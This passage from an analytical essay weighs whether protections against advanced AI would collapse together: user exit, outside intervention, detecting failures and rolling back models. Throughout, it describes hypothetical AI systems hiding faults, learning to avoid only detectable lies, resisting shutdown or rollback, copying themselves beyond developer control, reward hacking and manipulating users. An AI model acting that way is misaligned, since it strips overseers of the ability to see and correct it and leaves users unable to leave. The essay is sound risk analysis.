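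| Users can leave | Power, since users control their own money and have alternatives; ability, since persuasion has limits | One system's control of what people need, or persuasion so good that nobody wants to go | Independent providers; an AI that respects refusal |
| Outsiders can intervene | Power, since officials can coerce the company and the company controls the model | A system its developer can't control, or officials who depend on it | Governments that still need their citizens; auditors with their own access to data |
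| People can see failures | Ability and motives, since systems seldom try to hide their faults and do it badly | A reason to hide faults and the skill to do it | Records the system can't alter; ways to inspect its goals directly |
| People can undo failures | Power, since the company controls the servers; motives, since the model doesn't resist | Copies outside the company's control, resistance, or people's dependence on the model | Stored earlier versions; limits on where the model runs; goals that allow correction |

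Only the first protection depends mainly on what the system is able to do, and much of it is already gone for agents that plan for days. The others depend at least partly on the system's power or motives. A system could therefore be far more capable than any human and still leave most of the protections in the table in place, as long as it neither gained power nor wanted to. People disagree about how likely that is.

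### The case that they fall together

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's good behavior now doesn't show that it will behave well later. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time isn't necessarily 95 percent nice. Its behavior depends on its options as well as its preferences, and a superintelligence would have far more options.

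Suppose an assistant values honest help at 7, flattery at 5 and refusal at 2. It helps honestly every time, so testers find no fault. It would give a value of 9 to turning its user into someone who is always grateful, but it doesn't know how to do that. Once it learns how, it stops helping and works on that instead, although its values haven't changed. Testers could not have discovered this preference by watching it choose among the first three options.

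The same new ability would also weaken several protections at once, because a user whom the assistant has made grateful won't leave or complain. But the example shows only that good conduct is compatible with bad preferences, not how often training produces a hidden 9.

Carlsmith gives a reason why an AI might deliberately attack the protections. He considers systems that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion. Money, computers and influence will usually help such a system reach a faulty goal, whatever it is, and shutdown or retraining will usually get in the way. Writers on AI risk call this instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals converge on the same useful means.

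Carlsmith illustrates this with a game of hide-and-seek that OpenAI had AI agents play in a simulated room. The agents received no reward for touching the ramps and blocks, but the hiders learned to lock the ramps away so that the seekers couldn't use them. The break-in at Hugging Face, where the agents were pursuing a test score, is a more realistic case.

On this view, users who leave, regulators, and engineers with an old model in storage are all obstacles to an agent's goal, so the agent has the same reason to weaken every protection. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to stay.

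Carlsmith also expects warnings to become rarer as systems improve, whether or not developers have solved the problem. Weak systems misbehave where people will catch them, but a system that understands its overseers can predict what they will notice. If developers penalize a model for lying, it may learn only to avoid the lies they would detect. Even so, he doesn't treat disaster as the likely result. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 percent, and in 2022 raised it to more than 10 percent.

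Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, starts from two faults in existing systems. ChatGPT tends to state falsehoods confidently. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an AI agent that earned points for hitting targets along the course learned to circle around hitting the same targets and never finished the race.

Anyone could see that this boat wasn't trying to win. But Dung points out that if the targets had been elsewhere, the highest-scoring route might have led slowly to the finish. Observers might then have concluded that the agent was simply bad at racing.

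From these cases he infers that misalignment is hard to predict and fix, sometimes hard to detect, and the usual result of machine learning unless developers work to prevent it. He expects most of this to get worse as systems become more capable. A more capable system finds more ways to score well without doing what its designers intended. People also struggle to judge work beyond their own ability, such as a scientific paper by a system that reasons better than they do.

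Dung's most serious claim is that people might be unable to correct or switch off a misaligned AI that surpassed them, because almost any goal would give it a reason to resist. This claim again relies on instrumental convergence, a thesis he explicitly declines to evaluate, and not on his cases. Neither the boat nor ChatGPT did anything to stop its designers from retraining it. Present misalignment is therefore decent evidence that failures will get harder to see, but very little evidence that they will become impossible to undo.

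Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, argues that instrumental convergence isn't enough to show that an AI would destroy humanity. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always want more. Predicting humanity's destruction requires the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of plausible goals, an AI's best course is to pursue power even if doing so destroys humanity. Svarc adds that an AI's goals might include deferring to people or avoiding violent conflict.

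Carlsmith's best answer to this is that whether an agent seeks power depends partly on how much it must give up to get it. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. Svarc's father stops seeking power partly because getting more would leave him less time with his children. A superintelligence might be able to block a rollback with almost no effort, so even a slight preference for staying as it is could be enough to make it do so.

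This answer does not refute Svarc's point about deference. An AI that cares about not overriding people will leave resources alone even when they are easy to take. The two sides most need to settle whether training can reliably produce such an AI.

### Losing the protections without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose exit and oversight even if no AI ever sought power. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people deliberately control them, through means such as voting, strikes and boycotts, but more because these institutions need people's work and spending. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP, and payments for labor have stayed at around 60 percent for more than a century. If AI does most of the work, less money will reach people, and companies and states will have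 less reason to serve them.

A boycott would put much less pressure on a company if people made up only a small share of its sales, even though they would be as free to leave as before. If a company makes 70 percent of its sales to people and a tenth of them stop buying, it loses 7 percent of its revenue and will probably respond. If people account for only 5 percent of its sales, the same boycott costs it half a percent.

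All of this can happen without anyone intending it. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that moves faster by letting AI decide. Workers and employers stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace, which makes replacement more likely. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. Companies that gain from automation can also spend some of the money to change laws and public opinion in its favor.

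People as a whole could lose influence even if every AI system had good motives and did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that aligning individual systems isn't enough. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this loss of influence.

One reply is that people would notice and vote themselves a share of the wealth while their votes still counted, but they haven't had much to notice so far. The journalist Derek Thompson points to average economic growth, unemployment below 5 percent, and rising employment even in some jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation, according to Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of his view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

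Kulveit and colleagues answer that, in the milder version of their scenario, people share in the growth and may even become richer while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. Good economic figures therefore don't rule the scenario out. But a theory that fits both hardship and prosperity is hard to test with economic data, so its defenders need to say which measurements would count against it. One reasonable measure would be the share of spending decisions that people still make for themselves.

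The scenario also depends on AI continuing to improve without interruption. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies this as an assumption they share. If customers lost their incomes, the economy might be unable to keep paying for bigger data centers. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that mostly serves AI operations and so no longer needs human customers, but the economy would first have to get through the transition to that state.

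### The case that some last

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people will keep control of AI, which they compare to electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and diffusion, the process by which people and organizations adopt those products. Organizations and regulators adapt slowly, so in fields where mistakes are dangerous, diffusion lags decades behind what the technology can do.

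Their later guide to *AI as Normal Technology* concludes that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it. Many of the limits on an AI's power therefore lie outside the system, and they think this would remain true even if AI began to improve itself. In the table's terms, ability becomes power only when people hand power over. For example, a hospital can buy a highly capable diagnostic system and still require a doctor's signature on every prescription.

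The main defense against catastrophe in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay is resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. The essay's example is computer security. Automated tools have been better than unaided humans at finding software flaws for years. Anyone could download them, but defenders used them too, and software became safer. The change was rough, and for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. The essay also concedes that the US government has done too little to build resilience against AI.

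Computer security is good evidence that superhuman skill in one area needn't overturn everything. But a flaw-finding tool does nothing until somebody runs it, so the history of these tools shows how society copes when people misuse a capable tool, not how it would cope with a capable system that acts on its own.

The break-in at Hugging Face, which began inside a test, counts against the claim that risks arrive only with deployment. Kapoor and Narayanan note that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. Slow adoption also protects hospitals better than it protects individuals, because most people can start using a chatbot without a regulator's approval.

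Their argument also doesn't cover superintelligence, which *AI as Normal Technology* dismisses as "incoherent as usually conceptualized". In the same essay, they reject scenarios in which capability increases suddenly, so they see no need to imagine a world further ahead. They may be right that no such jump is coming. If so, the protections will have more time to adapt, but they might still fail against a system far more capable than its overseers.

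In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, doubts that institutions can keep up with AI. He expects that fixing problems as they arise will work for AI in the short term, as it has for thousands of earlier inventions. But he recalls that Admiral William Leahy, an explosives expert, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Institutions that rely on experts may get little warning when the experts are wrong.

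There are historical examples on both sides. Carlsmith mentions that accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, and that societies have refused to clone humans although the technology seemed tempting. But scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and emissions are still a problem. Carlsmith thinks people might well catch and contain a series of increasingly serious AI failures, because getting power is much harder than wanting it. For example, a system that needs new technology may have to build laboratories and factories, which are hard to hide.

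### Rival systems and protections built on purpose

Many stories about losing every protection at once involve a single dominant AI. If there were several AIs, users could switch between them and use one to check another's work. Carlsmith adds that whether any bid for power succeeds depends on the opposition, which by then would have advanced AI of its own.

How much this helps depends on whether the systems fail independently. Suppose ten companies each have a 20 percent chance of building an AI that traps its users. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is about one in ten million. But if there is a 10 percent chance that a shared training method makes all ten AIs trap their users, there is at least a 10 percent chance that users will have no safe alternative. Today's chatbots share some faults, as the two in Allan Brooks's case did.

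Having several AIs doesn't guarantee freedom for humans either. Carlsmith observes that humans as a group control what happens to chimpanzees, even though no single person or institution rules the world. Rivalry can also push developers to cut corners on safety, but it doesn't have to. Drug companies compete fiercely without abandoning safety, possibly because of regulation and legal liability.

People can also build protections on purpose, such as keeping an earlier version of a model. They don't need the newer model's goodwill to do this, but restoring the old version helps only if the new one stops running. Carlsmith imagines an AI that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers, where its developer can't easily remove it.

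Nielsen thinks switching a system off could become impractical even without such resistance. We couldn't simply turn off Facebook or X if they did more harm than good, he says, because society relies on them and powerful people have an interest in keeping them. Users had already shown this on a small scale when they brought back GPT‑4o.

Outside evaluators can report faults that a company would rather overlook, but they can't easily find out what a system would do with options it doesn't yet have. Carlsmith suggests searching for inputs that bring out bad goals, learning to read goals from a system's internal workings, and using trusted AIs to help monitor others. Each method would have to improve as fast as the systems it checks.

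Developers could instead limit what they build. Carlsmith argues that an AI skilled at medical research but not at hacking or persuasion would be about as useful for curing cancer and much less dangerous. He also thinks giving AIs only short-term goals might help. But customers will want systems that can run a factory or a company for years.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to some precautions for a different reason. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they warn that drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. This objection mostly doesn't apply to stored versions and outside evaluators, because they are worth having even for an ordinary chatbot.

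### Whether a near miss would let people leave

An AI that came close to human values might keep some protections because it cared about them. But knowing that it valued human choice, or human contentment, would not be enough to tell whether it would let people leave.

An AI that tries to maximize the number of free choices people make might give everyone a thousand choices a year about what to eat, what work to do and whom to spend time with. A vote to shut the AI down is also a choice, but if the AI expects people to have fewer choices without it, it would do better by preventing that vote while leaving their other choices open.

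An AI could instead treat people's choices as a limit on what it may do. It would then let the vote go ahead even if it expected people to have fewer choices afterward. Both AIs value choice, and a developer might not be able to tell them apart if they offered users the same daily options.

Being free to leave doesn't always protect people, either. An AI that quietly shaped what people wanted could always let them leave, because nobody would want to. An AI might also respect the choices of the wrong beings. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one that counts almost all living things equally as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

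An AI whose goal was to keep people content wouldn't necessarily confine them. Most people hate captivity, so it would have a reason to let them go. Crude pressure to stay can also backfire, as the arm-grabbing message did in the companion-app experiments.

The danger comes when the AI can change what people object to. Suppose average contentment is 90 out of 100 with an open door, because some people leave and regret it. Locking the door lowers the average to 60, because people resent it. If the AI can remove the resentment, the average might rise to 95 with the door still locked. The AI's greater ability to alter people makes this possible, without any change in its goal.

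It therefore matters more whether the AI accepts people's decisions about it, and whether it is willing to change people to suit its plans, than whether it has learned to value their choice or their contentment.

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe an almost perfectly aligned AI that shares every human value except the love of novelty, so it repeats the same "best" day forever. They don't find this plausible, because engineers who could get everything else right would almost surely know how to keep the AI from acting until they had finished. If so, the smallest misalignments might also be the easiest to correct.

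That reasoning applies only to near misses that result from the engineers' skill. In Tomasik's SignFlip scenario, a random error reverses the work of a team that got everything right, and it could also reverse whatever the team did to make the AI accept correction.

### Where the comparison makes the future look too bad

Some present failures should become rarer as systems improve. A feed records what a viewer clicked but has little information about what he was glad to have watched. A chatbot may praise a user's plan to stop taking her medication because it hasn't been told that she has schizophrenia. A more capable system could infer such things or recognize that it should ask.

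Dung describes a similar gain in training. Human raters would mark down many of ChatGPT's false statements, but the model doesn't reliably generalize from that feedback to new questions. A more capable model might do this reliably.

Greater capability fixes only the failures caused by ignorance. A more capable feed that maximizes clicks could still choose the humiliation clip in the earlier example. Dung raises the same concern about ratings, because a model that gets better at pleasing raters learns to say what they think is true, even when they are wrong.

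Other failures come from a company's need for revenue, which gives it a reason to want users back each day. A superintelligence that ran its own affairs might have no use for subscriptions or advertising, and so no commercial reason to hold anyone's attention. It might still try to do so if training had made it value engagement, as in the story of Mink.

The need for revenue also restrains companies, because they have to keep their customers and worry about lawsuits and bad publicity. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that institutions serve people largely because they need people, an AI that needed nothing from us would have less reason to exploit us, but also less reason to treat us well.

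Dung and Carlsmith both note that misaligned systems tend to be less useful and so less attractive to release, which is another commercial restraint. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT‑6.1 Astra is consistent with this. The restraint does little to prevent flattery, because users rate flattering answers as better.

### Whether chatbots already know better

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that understanding doesn't lead to good behavior. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a page about AI-induced psychosis, where they ask readers to imagine a man named John. He agrees that it is harmful to flatter people who are close to psychosis, but then tells friends in that condition that they are geniuses uncovering important secrets. Yudkowsky and Soares would urge people not to give John power, whatever his reasons and however many others he helps. They say the same of chatbots, which can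 also agree that this flattery is harmful and then engage in it.

Carlsmith draws the same distinction more generally. He expects advanced AI to understand what people want, and he thinks the problem is getting it to pursue that for its own sake.

The chatbot cases show that a system can state a rule and still break it, but they don't show that the chatbot recognized what was happening when it did. John presumably knows which of his friends are unwell, but a chatbot that correctly answers a general question about delusions may still miss one that has grown over a hundred messages. That would explain why the second chatbot in Brooks's case recognized the delusion when it saw the claims fresh but could go along with one that developed gradually.

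Researchers could test this by copying a conversation at its midpoint and asking the model, in the copy, whether the user seems to be losing touch with reality. If the answer is yes but the model keeps flattering the user in the original conversation, the "knows better" argument is much stronger. If the answer is no, part of the problem is poor recognition, which greater capability should improve. The test is imperfect because the question itself might help the model detect a problem it would otherwise have missed.

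The evidence so far is mixed. In the audit by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT‑5 responded better than GPT‑4o as the user got worse, which looks like better recognition. But OpenAI had also trained GPT‑5 against sycophancy, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from greater capability.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is supported by the study by Williams and colleagues, in which a therapy chatbot dismissed the doctors' warning about methamphetamine. The chatbot had the information it needed, but training had rewarded it for giving advice that this information ruled out. A more capable model trained the same way might only justify such advice more convincingly.

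### Harder to correct, but not more likely

Losing the protections would make a near miss harder to correct, but not more likely. Whether a system is a near miss depends on what it values, while exit, outside intervention and rollback limit the harm once it acts. Suppose a system has a 2 percent chance of being a near miss, and people fail to correct one near miss in ten. The chance of lasting harm is then 0.2 percent. If people lose the protections and fail to correct nine in ten, the chance of lasting harm rises to 1.8 percent.

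Planning is a partial exception, since training that rewards long-term results can change what a system values as well as what it can do. Dung's argument also bears on the 2 percent, because he expects more capable systems to be harder to align. That might lead to more near misses, or to systems whose goals are far from human values.

People can easily confuse the two probabilities. A vivid account of why nobody could escape a distorted caretaker may make such a caretaker seem likely, even though the account only describes what would happen if one existed.

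Over several generations of models, however, the protections can affect how often new models have faults. OpenAI, for example, added sycophancy tests only after users complained. If users had been unable to see the flattery, or too content to object, OpenAI would have had less reason to add them, and its next model might have been more likely to have the same fault.
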